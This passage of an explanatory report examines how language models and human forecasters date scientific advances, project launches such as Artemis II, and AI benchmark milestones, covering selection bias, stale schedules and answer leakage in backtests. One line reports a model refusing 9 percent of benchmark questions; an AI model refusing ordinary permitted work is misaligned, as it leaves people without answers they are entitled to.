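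| 60 months | 41.6 months | 36% | 12.5 months | 29 months too late |

This may help explain why CUSP's results differ between subjects. Averaged over the six models, the date score was 0.46 for AI and 0.19 for chemistry, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the timing of AI progress is more predictable. They may be right, but if chemistry results simply take longer to arrive, even a forecaster with perfect knowledge of both fields would look roughly on time in AI and years too late in chemistry.

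Selection by occurrence can also hide the opposite error, which is expecting advances too soon. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the advances in the first example take 18 months on average, instead of 36, would give a median of 12.5 months. The advances in the collection took 11.8 months, so the forecasts would look almost perfect. A model that halved the true average time could therefore score an error of less than a month on a test like CUSP, so LLaMA's small error of four months is not evidence that its underlying estimates were accurate.

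### Lehmann's simulation

Lehmann calls the same effect "surprisingly-early bias" and demonstrated it with probability forecasts. He simulated 100,000 events, each with its own bell curve of possible dates and a randomly chosen deadline. An imaginary forecaster knew every curve, so it gave the exact chance that each event would happen by its deadline. Lehmann then checked the forecasts at ten points in time, counting only events whose outcome was known by then. These events happened more often than predicted at every point but the last, when every deadline had passed and the forecasts matched the outcomes.

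One of the Metaculus questions behind the shift described earlier was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. They took it in 2021, so the question counted as a yes five years before its deadline. Such questions made up under 2 percent of the Metaculus set, whereas every date question in CUSP is about something that has already happened.

CUSP's date questions have no deadlines, so leaving out questions whose deadlines haven't passed can't repair them. Lehmann prefers to ask forecasters for a separate probability for each year or other period. A tester could then check the probabilities for the years that have passed without waiting for the rest. This still requires a list of questions written before anyone knows the outcomes, including questions about advances that won't happen. Wu and colleagues have written some questions of this kind, such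 as how high the record temperature for superconductivity will be by the end of 2027, but the outcomes aren't known yet.

Human forecasters have shown the opposite bias to the models in CUSP. Rethink Priorities examined forecasts on Metaculus and on PredictionBook, a site where people record their own predictions, and found that people overestimated the chance that events would happen. The bias grew with the time until the question resolved. Selection by occurrence makes forecasts look too low, so it can't have caused this bias, and if it was present, the true bias was even larger. The questions weren't mainly about science, though, so the results don't show how well people would have predicted CUSP's dates.

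### Findings that nobody could have dated

Even with a complete list of questions, many of CUSP's would be close to impossible to answer. A materials scientist in 2023 might have had a view on when shielding films would improve, but it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted when they would reach both 70 decibels at one micrometre and 80 at 1.9. Paleka and colleagues found the same fault in questions that researchers had generated from news reports. They judged over 90 percent of one such set too specific for anyone to have asked in advance. One example was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street.

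The format makes this worse by requiring a date. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60 percent chance that nobody will ever report exactly this pair of figures. No median date exists, because the chance of the result never reaches 50 percent, but the forecaster still has to name a month. A distant one is a reasonable way to express doubt. Some of the models' late dates may therefore reflect doubt that the result will ever be reported more than an expectation of slow progress.

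CUSP's yes-or-no questions offer some support for this reading. Each one asks whether a method will achieve a result by the month in which the paper appeared, and most also have a false version, with one detail changed so that the answer is no. For the shielding film, the false version specified 75 and 85 decibels instead of 70 and 80. The models scored between 45 and 52 percent, so none did much better than guessing. But distinguishing 70 decibels from 75 two years ahead would be hard for any forecaster.

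The models differed sharply in how often they answered yes. GPT-4o answered yes to 19 percent of the true versions and 23 percent of the false ones, while LLaMA answered yes to 93 and 91 percent. GPT-4o also gave the latest dates on average and LLaMA the earliest. Each of these two models therefore seems to have a general pessimistic or optimistic tendency that affects both kinds of answer, whatever the result in question. These differences also mean that the bias towards yes in the 2024 Metaculus tournament isn't a fixed property of language models.

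### What remains of the finding

The evidence doesn't establish that models expect science to move too slowly. All the models' errors were in the direction we would expect from testing only advances that had already happened, and for a model like GPT-5.4, the instruction to name a future date could account for much of the remaining error. Without knowing how many similar results had still not been achieved by March 2026, we can't tell whether the average model's forecasts were too late, about right or even too early.

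GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 have training cutoffs only two months apart and answered questions from the same set, yet their average dates differ by 31 months. Selection by occurrence can't easily explain this gap, because it affects both models in the same way. At least one of them must therefore be poor at estimating how long such advances take, though CUSP can't show which.

The models' overconfidence also looks real. GPT-4o's stated confidence in its dates averaged 77 percent, but only 26 percent of the dates were within a year of the truth. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 60 and 33 percent. In the 36-month example, advances are slow and uncertain, so the perfect forecaster would give itself only a 34 percent chance of being within a year. It would be within a year for 43 percent of the advances in the collection, so selection alone would not have made it look overconfident. It is unclear, though,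 whether the models took "confidence" to mean the chance of being within a year or within some other margin.

Limited search did little to help the models date advances made after the cutoff, which suggests that more background reading is not enough. Selection affects this result less than it affects the signed errors, because the comparison uses the same advances with and without search. But the comparison can't show whether the models used the material badly or the material contained no useful clues.

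### Discoveries and projects with an official date

CUSP's results are weak evidence about forecasts for bridges and space probes, because models may err in the opposite direction when a project has an official date. A model that repeats a new telescope's official launch date will usually be too early. An unannounced discovery has no official date to copy, so the model has to rely on a general sense of how long research takes or fall back on a year it favours.

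Projects can also be listed before they are finished. GAO can list every major NASA project in development, including those that are late, paused or cancelled, and a tester can ask a model about all of them, whereas nobody can list every discovery that hasn't been made yet. A test on projects can therefore avoid selection by occurrence, but only if the tester keeps the unfinished ones. Suppose a model predicts that each of 20 bridges will take 30 months, and ten open by then. A tester who looks only at those ten will see that all of them opened on or before the predicted date, and may conclude that the model is too cautious. This would hide the planning fallacy if the model's predicted dates were in fact too early.

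Some research falls between the two. A measurement that needs a particular space telescope can't come before the launch, so a model that accepts the official launch date may expect the measurement too soon. CUSP doesn't report such results separately from chance findings. By definition, the planning fallacy persists even when the forecaster has a record of how long similar work took. CUSP never gave the models such a record for scientific advances, so it can't test whether their errors would persist.

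## What happens when a model's knowledge of a schedule is out of date?

Staleness, the error that comes from out-of-date information, can look just like the planning fallacy. If an organisation postpones a launch after a model's training cutoff, a forecast that repeats the last date in the training data will be too early even if the model itself is unbiased.

Suppose that at the cutoff a launch is officially 12 months away, and that the official date then slips by 0.4 months every month. After t months, the official date stands at month 12 + 0.4t, counted from the cutoff. The rocket launches when the calendar catches up with that date:

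t = 12 + 0.4t

t = 12 / (1 − 0.4) = 20 months

A year after the cutoff, someone asks the model for the launch date and it repeats month 12, which is 8 months too early. By then the official date has moved 4.8 months, to month 16.8. So 4.8 months of the error come from outdated knowledge, and a search that finds the current official date removes them. The other 3.2 months come from optimism in the current official date, which the model can still repeat after a search.

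The split depends on the day of the question:

| Months since cutoff | Current official date | Staleness | Optimism in the official date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Month 12.0 | 0 months | 8.0 months |
| 6 | Month 14.4 | 2.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 12 | Month 16.8 | 4.8 months | 3.2 months |
| 18 | Month 19.2 | 7.2 months | 0.8 months |

The model gives the same answer every time and is always 8 months too early, but the share of that error that a search could remove grows from zero to nine-tenths. To separate that share from the rest, a tester needs the official date as of the day of the forecast, as well as the actual launch date. Real models may also add their own margin to the date they remember. A tester can allow for this by asking each question twice, with and without the current official date, and comparing the answers.

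### The official dates of Artemis II

NASA's Artemis II mission, which sent four astronauts around the Moon, lifted off on 1 April 2026 (NASA, *Artemis II Launch*, 2026). NASA had changed the official launch date many times. In the table below, the first date comes from the Congressional Research Service (2021) and the third from AmericaSpace's *NASA Aims for NET Late November 2024 for Historic Artemis II Mission* (2023). The others come from NASA announcements, including one reported in Kekatos's *NASA could launch historic Artemis II mission around the moon* (2025).

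| Date of statement | Launch date given | Calendar months too early |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | August 2023 | 32 |
| November 2021 | No later than May 2024 | 23 |
| August 2023 | Late November 2024 | 17 |
| January 2024 | September 2025 | 7 |
| December 2024 | April 2026 | 0 |
| September 2025 | As early as February 2026 | 2 |
| February 2026 | March 2026 at the earliest | 1 |

A model with a cutoff of December 2023, like LLaMA 3.3, might repeat the November 2024 target. NASA replaced that target in January 2024, citing a battery problem and a faulty circuit in the capsule's life support, among other things. If the model had given the old date in February 2024, it would have been 17 months too early. Ten of those months would have come from outdated knowledge and seven from optimism in the new official date.

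By January 2025, the error in the same answer would have come entirely from outdated knowledge, and a search would have removed it. NASA (2024) had just moved the launch to April 2026 after investigating damage to the heat shield on an earlier flight, and that date held. These figures come from the official dates, not from a real model's forecasts. They also show that real schedules can move in jumps. A search just before the January 2024 announcement would have found the old target and removed none of the error.

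The newest date was not always the most accurate. In September 2025, NASA officials said that Artemis II could launch as early as February 2026, but the older April date was right. NASA gave up the February window after a practice fuelling of the rocket, then missed the March window because of a problem with helium flow, according to BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *NASA Artemis II launch dates*. A model that dropped "as early as" and gave February as the expected date would have been two months too early. That phrase gives only the earliest possible date, as does "NET" ("no earlier than") in AmericaSpace's headline.

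Artemis II is a convenient illustration because it slipped so often, and many NASA projects slip far less.

### When old information makes forecasts too late

When events arrive sooner than people expected, staleness has the opposite effect and makes a model's forecasts too late. Suppose that at the cutoff, experts expect a computer program to pass a certain test in 24 months, and that their expected date then moves half a month earlier every month. The program passes after 24 / (1 + 0.5) = 16 months. A year after the cutoff, the experts expect it to pass at month 18. A model that repeats month 24 is 8 months too late. Six of those months come from staleness, and the other two from the error in the experts' current date.

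AI milestones are likely to show this kind of error. If a test mixed them with rocket launches, the early and late errors could cancel, and the average would hide that the model's information was badly out of date on both.

### Do models know how much time has passed?

A model could allow for some staleness without a search if it had the current date and its training cutoff. For example, it could infer that a launch due 12 months after the cutoff has probably slipped by now. A model that treats the cutoff as the present has no basis for this adjustment, and the direction of its error depends on the wording of the question. In the launch example, such a model gives month 12 when asked for the date, which is 8 months too early. If it is asked a year after the cutoff how long the wait will be, it answers 12 months. Twelve months from the day of the question is month 24, which is 4 months too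 late.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, tested in two ways which year models treat as the present. One was to ask. The other used grammar. After the words "In 1960 there", a model will usually continue with "was", and after a year far in the future, with "will". The first year for which present and future verbs become more likely than past ones is the year the model treats as current.

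For 13 models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, this year differed from the training cutoff by about 10 months on average. It was earlier than the cutoff year for eight of the models and later for only one. A model's sense of the present may therefore be older than its cutoff suggests.

Giving a model a new date in the prompt changed the year it stated in 94.6 percent of cases, across 351 different years. It changed the year implied by verb tense in only 1.7 percent of cases. A model told that it is 2026 can repeat the year correctly and still use verb tenses as if it were 2023. It isn't clear how much this affects forecasts, because choosing a verb tense is very different from predicting a launch date, and the 13 models tested were fairly small.

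Agents face a related problem when a conversation stretches over days or weeks. An agent that looked up a launch date in March should probably look again if the user returns in June. For *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) built 1,864 conversations in which an agent had looked something up and the user asked about it again. Each had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. People judged whether the agent should use its search tool again or answer from what it had, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear verdict.

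They then tested 18 models. Each model's score was the average of two percentages: how often it searched again when people thought it should, and how often it answered directly when people thought that was enough. A model that always searched would score 50 percent. The best score was just above 55 percent without timestamps on the messages, and no model exceeded 65 percent with them.

Timestamps made most models search more often, whether or not people thought a search was needed. Models also searched more in longer conversations, which suggests they used the number of messages as a rough measure of age. The written reasoning of the Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4 percent of cases.

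A general reminder to be aware of the time elapsed had almost no effect, much as simply reminding the Waterloo students of the past did little. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but had little effect on most other models. When Cheng and colleagues trained small open models further on such cases, the models improved greatly. None of the 18 models is current, so newer ones may do better, but the results are a reason to tell an agent explicitly to check a schedule again.

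### When news helps and when it harms

Searching for news removes staleness only if the model uses what it finds sensibly. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, covering January to July 2025. The models answered once with only the question and its date, and once with up to ten news extracts from before that date. The table averages the accuracy of the four models:

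| Subject | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

Accuracy across all six subjects fell only slightly, from 64 to 62 percent. GPT-5 gained about 3 points from the news, while the three older models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, lost between 2 and 4. Each subject had only 25 questions, so a single answer moves a model's score in that subject by 4 points, and the smaller differences may be chance. The technology questions are the most likely to include product releases, but Karkar and Chopra don't report those separately.

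Karkar and Chopra also read the models' explanations to see how news had turned right answers into wrong ones. One question asked whether US tariffs on China would be above 150 percent by the end of June. Without news, a model answered no, citing precedent and the obstacles to such a policy. With news, it switched to yes after reading headlines from late April and May that called a rise to 150 percent "likely", but the rise did not happen. Karkar and Chopra call this rumour overweighting. The model had treated reports that something might happen as evidence that it would happen by the deadline. A model could make the same mistake with an announced launch date.

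Recent headlines also led a model to predict that a share index would pass a level it didn't reach. In another case, news changed how a model interpreted a question about whether applications to MATS would open in March. Without news, the model treated MATS as an academic programme that had opened applications in March before, and correctly answered yes. With news extracts, which were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, also abbreviated to MATS, it answered no.

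In all three examples, the model first relied on how such things usually go (the outside view), then switched to the details of the case (the inside view) after seeing the news. Karkar and Chopra picked the examples to illustrate failures, so we can't tell from them how often this happens. But a search could remove the 4.8 months of staleness in the launch example and also make the model less likely to correct the remaining 3.2 months. In CUSP, where the questions had no official date to update, search limited to older material did little to improve forecasts of advances made after the cutoff.

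### How tests on past events leak the answer

A tester who wants quick results can ask a model about missions that have already flown and treat its answers as forecasts. But if the model's training text covers the launch, the model may repeat the date from that text instead of forecasting it. Suppose its forecasts are 8 months too early on average, but it repeats the true date for half of the missions. The test would then measure an average error of 4 months, half the bias in the model's actual forecasts.

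Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) measured this kind of memory in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. They gave LLaMA 3.3 a company's name and a date, with no news, and asked whether the company's share price had risen or fallen that day, with "unknown" as a third option. The model gave "up" a probability of 0.9999 for Kodak on 29 July 2020, when news of a government loan sent the shares up by as much as 318 percent.

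The model's tendency to name a direction was well above zero throughout the years its training text covered and fell almost to zero right after the cutoff. Its forecasts from news headlines also predicted returns better where this measure of memory was higher, but not in 2024, after the cutoff. Some of its apparent skill was therefore memory. A tester could adapt the method to space missions by asking the model for each launch date with no other information and leaving out any mission it can date. Memory probably affects forecasts for famous missions most, because so many people write about them afterwards.

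Using only events after the cutoff helps, but Paleka and colleagues warn that published cutoffs are unreliable. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 replied that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When told its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit. Leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff reduces the risk, and using only events after the model's release removes it, as long as the developer doesn't add later facts to the model's standing instructions.

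A model can also work out an answer from the fact that it is being tested. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model can infer from being scored in 2025 that she did not. The researchers found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one existing forecasting set and 10 percent in another could be answered this way.

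Mission schedules allow the same inference. A tester in June 2026 who asks for the Artemis II launch date "as of 2024" needs an actual date to score the answer, so the launch must have happened by June 2026. The remedy for selection by occurrence, which is to leave out questions whose deadlines haven't passed, also works here. The tester could still ask "Will Artemis II launch by December 2025?", because by June 2026 the answer would be known whether or not the mission had launched by that deadline.

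A search limited to pages published before a launch can also leak the launch date, because pages may be updated later. The BBC Sky at Night page on Artemis II began as a running blog about the coming launch but now opens with the date and time of lift-off, and such a search might still return it.

### Can a model ignore what it knows?

An easier approach is to tell the model to disregard everything after a certain date. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) checked whether three open models could do this when forecasting the US economy. Each prompt gave the current interest rate, inflation and economic growth, and asked the model to forecast one of them a year ahead. It also told the model to ignore anything else it knew from after a date three years earlier.

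Eliseev and Seleznev then changed the stated current date to February 2030 and kept the economic figures and the limit on knowledge the same. A model that followed the instruction should have given similar forecasts in both versions, since it would have used the same information. They did this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version.

All three models, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, failed for all three economic measures. The gaps were especially large around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. When the figures for November 2008 carried their true date, the models usually read them as the start of a recession and forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates than when the same figures were dated 2030. Kimi-K2 often referred openly to events it was supposed to ignore. DeepSeek's explanations often looked sound, and only the comparison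 with 2030 gave reason to suspect a leak, so reading a model's reasoning is not enough to rule one out.

In a second test, the models were supposed to use only what was known on the forecast date, which is the usual limit in practice. They failed again. Qwen3, forecasting from August 2008, mentioned the sharp fall in oil prices at the end of that year.

A failed test doesn't prove that a model used later knowledge, because the model might treat 2005 and 2030 differently for some other reason. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev moved the limit to August 2025, close to the models' release, and compared forecasts for dates up to 2035. The forecasts varied with the date, but usually by much less than in the main test.

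The instruction also depends on a model's ability to sort its knowledge by date. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, asked GPT-4.1 to put historical events in order, using only events whose years it had already given correctly. It ordered two events correctly in every trial, five events in 45 percent of trials, and twenty events in none. Models without extended reasoning also did badly at selecting US presidents who met a condition and then ordering them, mostly because of errors in the selection. GPT-5 did both tasks perfectly at its medium and high reasoning settings.

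Newer reasoning models may therefore understand the instruction well enough, but following it is harder because later knowledge can affect a forecast without appearing in the explanation. For a mission, the instruction could also create an error in the opposite direction. A model told to answer as if it were May 2021 might repeat the belief at the time that Artemis II would fly in August 2023, and so appear to have a planning fallacy that it wouldn't show in ordinary use.

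Asking about events that haven't happened yet avoids all of these leaks, but the tester has to wait for the results. For a forecast of Artemis II made in May 2021, the wait would have been almost five years.

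## Do models predict AI milestones too early or too late?

Models have predicted AI milestones both too early and too late, though most of their forecast dates have not yet passed. In April 2026, six models all predicted that one benchmark score would arrive later than it did. On another benchmark, most of them predicted slightly more progress by October than companies had reported by then. Human forecasts of AI have a similarly mixed record. The answer depends largely on whether the milestone is a building, a product release, a test score or a measure of how widely people use AI.

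### Four kinds of milestone

Data centres and chip plants are construction projects with official schedules, so the overrun records of other large projects are relevant. In May 2020 the chipmaker TSMC said its first Arizona plant would start production in 2024. In 2023 it moved the date to 2025, citing a shortage of skilled workers, but mass production began in the last quarter of 2024. Intel said in January 2022 that its Ohio plants would start production in 2025, and in February 2025 it moved the start to 2030 or 2031. A model that repeated each company's first date would have been right about Arizona and, if Intel keeps to its new schedule, at least five years too early about Ohio. Some data centres are built much faster, as xAI's Colossus was.

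Companies often announce a release only when the model is nearly finished, and the date they give may be vague. On 23 September 2026, 智东西's *Anthropic深夜放大招* reported that Anthropic planned to release Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in the coming weeks. By November, Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* listed Sonnet 5.5 among the models that security teams could apply to use, but did not mention Haiku 5.5. "Coming weeks" is too vague to score as met or missed. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot gave a more precise date for its Kimi K3 model, promising the full weights by the 27th. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page shows that the model was posted there, but not on which day. Targets set further ahead can slip by months. xAI's Grok 5 was still unreleased five months after its target.

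Capability milestones include benchmark scores and broader abilities, such as automating AI research. They usually have no official date that a model could repeat as its forecast. One such milestone came in May 2026, when a model reached 83 percent on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI agents operate a computer.

Adoption milestones concern how much people use AI, pay for it or worry about it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast developments in 2025. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

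### What six models forecast in April 2026

The best evidence on models' own forecasts comes from CUSP's Time Capsule, a set of questions described in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. Nobody knew the answers when the models responded, so the Time Capsule avoids the selection by occurrence that affects CUSP's questions about past advances.

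One question gave the models the best OSWorld-Verified score in April 2026, 79.6 percent, and asked when the best score would reach 83 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4 percent in May, earlier than all six models had forecast. But the score came so soon that a forecast could hardly have been too early. Epoch AI puts the best OSWorld score at the end of 2025 at 72.6 percent. If that figure is comparable, extending a straight line from December through April would have given a forecast of June, also slightly too late.

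Claude Mythos Preview may even have passed the 83 percent threshold before the models answered. R&D World (2026) listed its score as 85.4 percent in June, but the model probably existed in April, because its scores on another benchmark match the April records that the CUSP researchers gave. Companies sometimes revise a model's score after retesting it, so the date on which a model reached 83 percent depends on which measurement counts.

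The models also forecast the best scores on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Companies report HLE scores with and without tools such as web search. A forecast score that is too high for its date is too early, because it expects progress sooner than it comes. The models gave these forecasts for the best score with tools, starting from 64.7 percent in April 2026:

| Model | October 2026 | April 2027 | October 2027 |
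|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 78% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 72% | 73% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 69.5% | 72% | 78% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 71% | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75% | 73% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 72% | 78% |

The best published score barely changed over the summer and then rose quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) dates the model to 22 September, and the company's November table lists its score as 67.7 percent. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, a collection of published scores, lists 70.0 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. In November, Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Fable 5.2.

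| Date in 2026 | Best published score with tools | October forecasts below this score |
|---|---|---|
| April | 64.7% | 0 of 6 |
| Late September | 67.7% | 0 of 6 |
| Late October | 70.0% | 2 of 6 |
| November | 74.2% | 5 of 6 |

At the end of October, four of the six forecasts were slightly too early. Three of those four scores were reached in November, so those forecasts were only about a month early. The fourth, GPT-OSS's 75 percent, had still not been reached.

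The models were about right on the near date, but most of their forecasts for April 2027 were too late. Four of the six expected a score of 72 or 73 percent that month, and Fable 5.2 passed that five months early. It also passed Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecast for October 2027, eleven months early. On average, the models expected a gain of 6.7 points in the first six months and only 5.9 in the next twelve, but this slowdown had not come by November. The higher forecasts for 2027 may still prove too early, but we can't know that until those dates arrive.

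The six October forecasts for scores without tools ranged from 59 to 68 percent and averaged 62.7. R&D World lists 59.0 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June, and Vellum, a software company, later gave 60.9 percent for Fable 5.1. Five of the six forecasts were higher than 60.9 percent, so they were too early by that measure. But Opus 5.5 or Kimi K3.1 Pro may have scored higher without tools, and if either reached 63 percent, five of the six forecasts were at or below the record.

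Some of the forecasts were also impossible, because the best score so far can't go down. GPT-OSS predicted that the best score with tools would drop from 75 to 73 percent between October and April, and DeepSeek R1 predicted that the best score without tools would drop from 64 to 62 percent during 2027. These two models seem to have forecast each date separately instead of following one path of progress.

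All six models are old by current standards. Nobody else seems to have published dated AI forecasts that models made in 2026 and their outcomes. Other Time Capsule questions remain open, such as whether any design other than the transformer, which underlies most current language models, will top a leading benchmark by December 2028. The published examples include no data centres or product releases, so they provide no evidence of how models forecast either.

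### Which score counts?

These errors of a few points are no larger than the differences between ways of measuring the same model. Fable 5 scored 57.8 percent on HLE without tools, according to company figures listed by Vellum. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports an independent score of 53 percent, lower partly because the model refused 9 percent of the questions. That was the highest independent score on record, but it was below the April company record that the forecasting models were given as a starting point. A forecast of 59 percent would have been about 1 point too high by the company figure and 6 points too high by the independent one.

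The software through which a model takes a test, called a harness, can greatly change its score. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a harness for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games. The same model scored three times as high when the harness let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history when that grew too long. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own harness and 62.7 percent with a neutral one. If the question were when a model would reach 90 percent, the answer would be September 2026 with OpenAI's harness and "not yet" with the neutral one.

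Testers may also abandon a benchmark before a forecast falls due. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists HLE among its legacy tests and uses a version called HLE-Diamond instead. If companies stop reporting scores on the original, there may never be a clear result to check the models' October 2027 forecasts against. HLE scores still have room to rise, but on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best score was already 94.6 percent in April. All six models' forecasts for October fell between 95.2 and 96.5 percent. With so little room left, a forecast could be wrong by a year and miss the score by only a point or two.

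### How well have people forecast AI?

The people in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed made their forecasts around the start of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were hardly sceptics about AI. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 compare with the outcomes as follows:

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
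| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems, where 1 matches human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% | Too early |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | Too late |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 62% | 82% | Too late |
| Combined annualised revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too late |
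| Americans who name computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | about 0.6% | Too early |

These errors are easier to compare in months. The best Cybench score rose from 35 to 82 percent during 2025. At a steady pace, it would have passed the forecast 62 percent after about seven months, so that forecast was about five months too late. The SWE-bench forecast was at most about five months too early, since R&D World reports a score of 88.6 percent for Opus 4.8, the May 2026 model.

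Revenue was also about five months ahead of the forecast, assuming steady percentage growth. Part of that error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the old figure. The same multiple of the true figure would have been $21.8 billion, which closes about 40 percent of the gap. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew by a factor of 4.8 in a year, faster than most forecasters expected.

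Forecasts in an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI progress also didn't all err in the same direction. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned the tournament in 2019, and 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts showed no bias, but benchmark scores rose faster than forecasters expected, while computing power and the number of AI papers grew more slowly. Forecasts of economic measures were slightly too high, though the difference could be due to chance.

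The tournament is weak evidence about AI's wider effects. Its computing questions included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and its six-month counts of papers depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before or soon after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that the best model scored 8.3 percent on HLE at launch, and that the exam's creators thought it plausible that models would exceed 50 percent by the end of 2025. The record was 48.4 percent on 12 February 2026 and had passed 50 percent by April. The creators' date was therefore two to four months too early, though "plausible" is a weaker claim than a best guess.

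CUSP directly compared people with GPT-4o on dating 100 past AI advances, giving both the same background material. People scored 0.65 and GPT-4o scored 0.54, equivalent to missing every date by about four and six months respectively. The participants answered after the events had happened, and although they were told to skip any they recognised, faint memories may still have helped them. GPT-4o is also much older than current models. The scores don't show whether its dates were too early or too late.

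Forecasts of when AI will automate research can't be checked yet, but some have moved much earlier. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, the AI Futures Project, forecasts the arrival of AI that could replace the best human AI researchers. All of its forecasters now expect such AI in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. Before the update, the earliest of their forecasts gave only a 50 percent chance of it arriving before 2029. If the new forecast is right, the old ones were more than a year too late. But the new forecast is also untested, and it rests mainly on an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one company. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reported that the model was far from substituting for the company's researchers, and that internal measures showed no sustained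 doubling of the company's pace of development due to AI. A smaller speed-up would be consistent with both findings.

### Which past cases should a forecaster use?

Much of the disagreement about AI timelines is over which reference class to use. Some forecasters compare AI milestones with late projects and failed predictions about AI, which suggests adding time. Others extend measured trends in AI performance, which often suggests an earlier date than people expect.

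One reason to add time to a forecast is that plans with many steps can be delayed at any of them. A company that wants to automate its research needs chips, power, a data centre, a successful training run and tools its staff trust, and any of these can be late. AI also has a long history of predictions that came true much later than promised, even when well-informed experts made them. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, after 39 years, a slip ratio of 3.9.

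The main weakness of this argument is how people choose the cases. Simon and Newell's prediction is famous because it failed, and a forecaster who uses a reference class of famous failures will always see a reason to add time. A fair class would also include predictions that AI would take longer than it did, such as the median forecasts for Cybench and revenue. A benchmark score also has no planned duration that a forecaster could multiply by the slip ratio of a nuclear plant.

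Extending a trend is also an outside view, because it relies on how quickly AI has actually improved rather than on anyone's plan. For example, if the length of task that AI can complete doubles every six months, and a milestone requires tasks 16 times as long, the milestone is four doublings away, or 24 months. Delays that affected past models are already part of the trend, so multiplying the 24 months by a slip ratio would count them twice. Epoch AI suggests that the forecasts for Cybench were too low partly because some forecasters considered how hard the benchmark was instead of extending its trend.

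A trend in scores may not measure the milestone. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined public data on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a task length measured by METR, so there is little basis for linking the two. About 73 percent of the quantitative results came from a single METR programme, so an error in its method could affect most of the evidence.

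A forecaster could also mistake a change of test for faster progress by combining scores from two versions without adjustment. METR's measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with a 50% success rate. Costa compared seven systems on an old and a new version of this measure. When one system's task length was twice another's on the old version, it was about 2.3 times as long on the new one. In the example above, the same progress would then give a doubling time of about five months, so four doublings would take 20 months instead of 24. Seven systems are too few to estimate the relationship between the versions well.

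Even a perfect measure of performance on short, well-defined tasks would not show how much slower progress is in real research, which involves large amounts of code and many tasks at once. Revenue also grew faster than people expected, which trend forecasters can cite as evidence from real customers, but paying for a tool is still far from letting it run a research programme.

The short-term record can't settle the argument. In the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as people who expected them later. Two forecasters can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about how close those scores are to human-level ability. Trends seem the better guide to a benchmark score within the next year, as long as the test stays the same and scores aren't close to its maximum. Records of past overruns are the better guide to when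 a new chip plant will be finished. Research automation fits neither class well, because nobody has completed a project like it and no benchmark clearly measures it. A forecaster should therefore give it a wide range that includes the dates from both methods.

### The risk of one correction for everything

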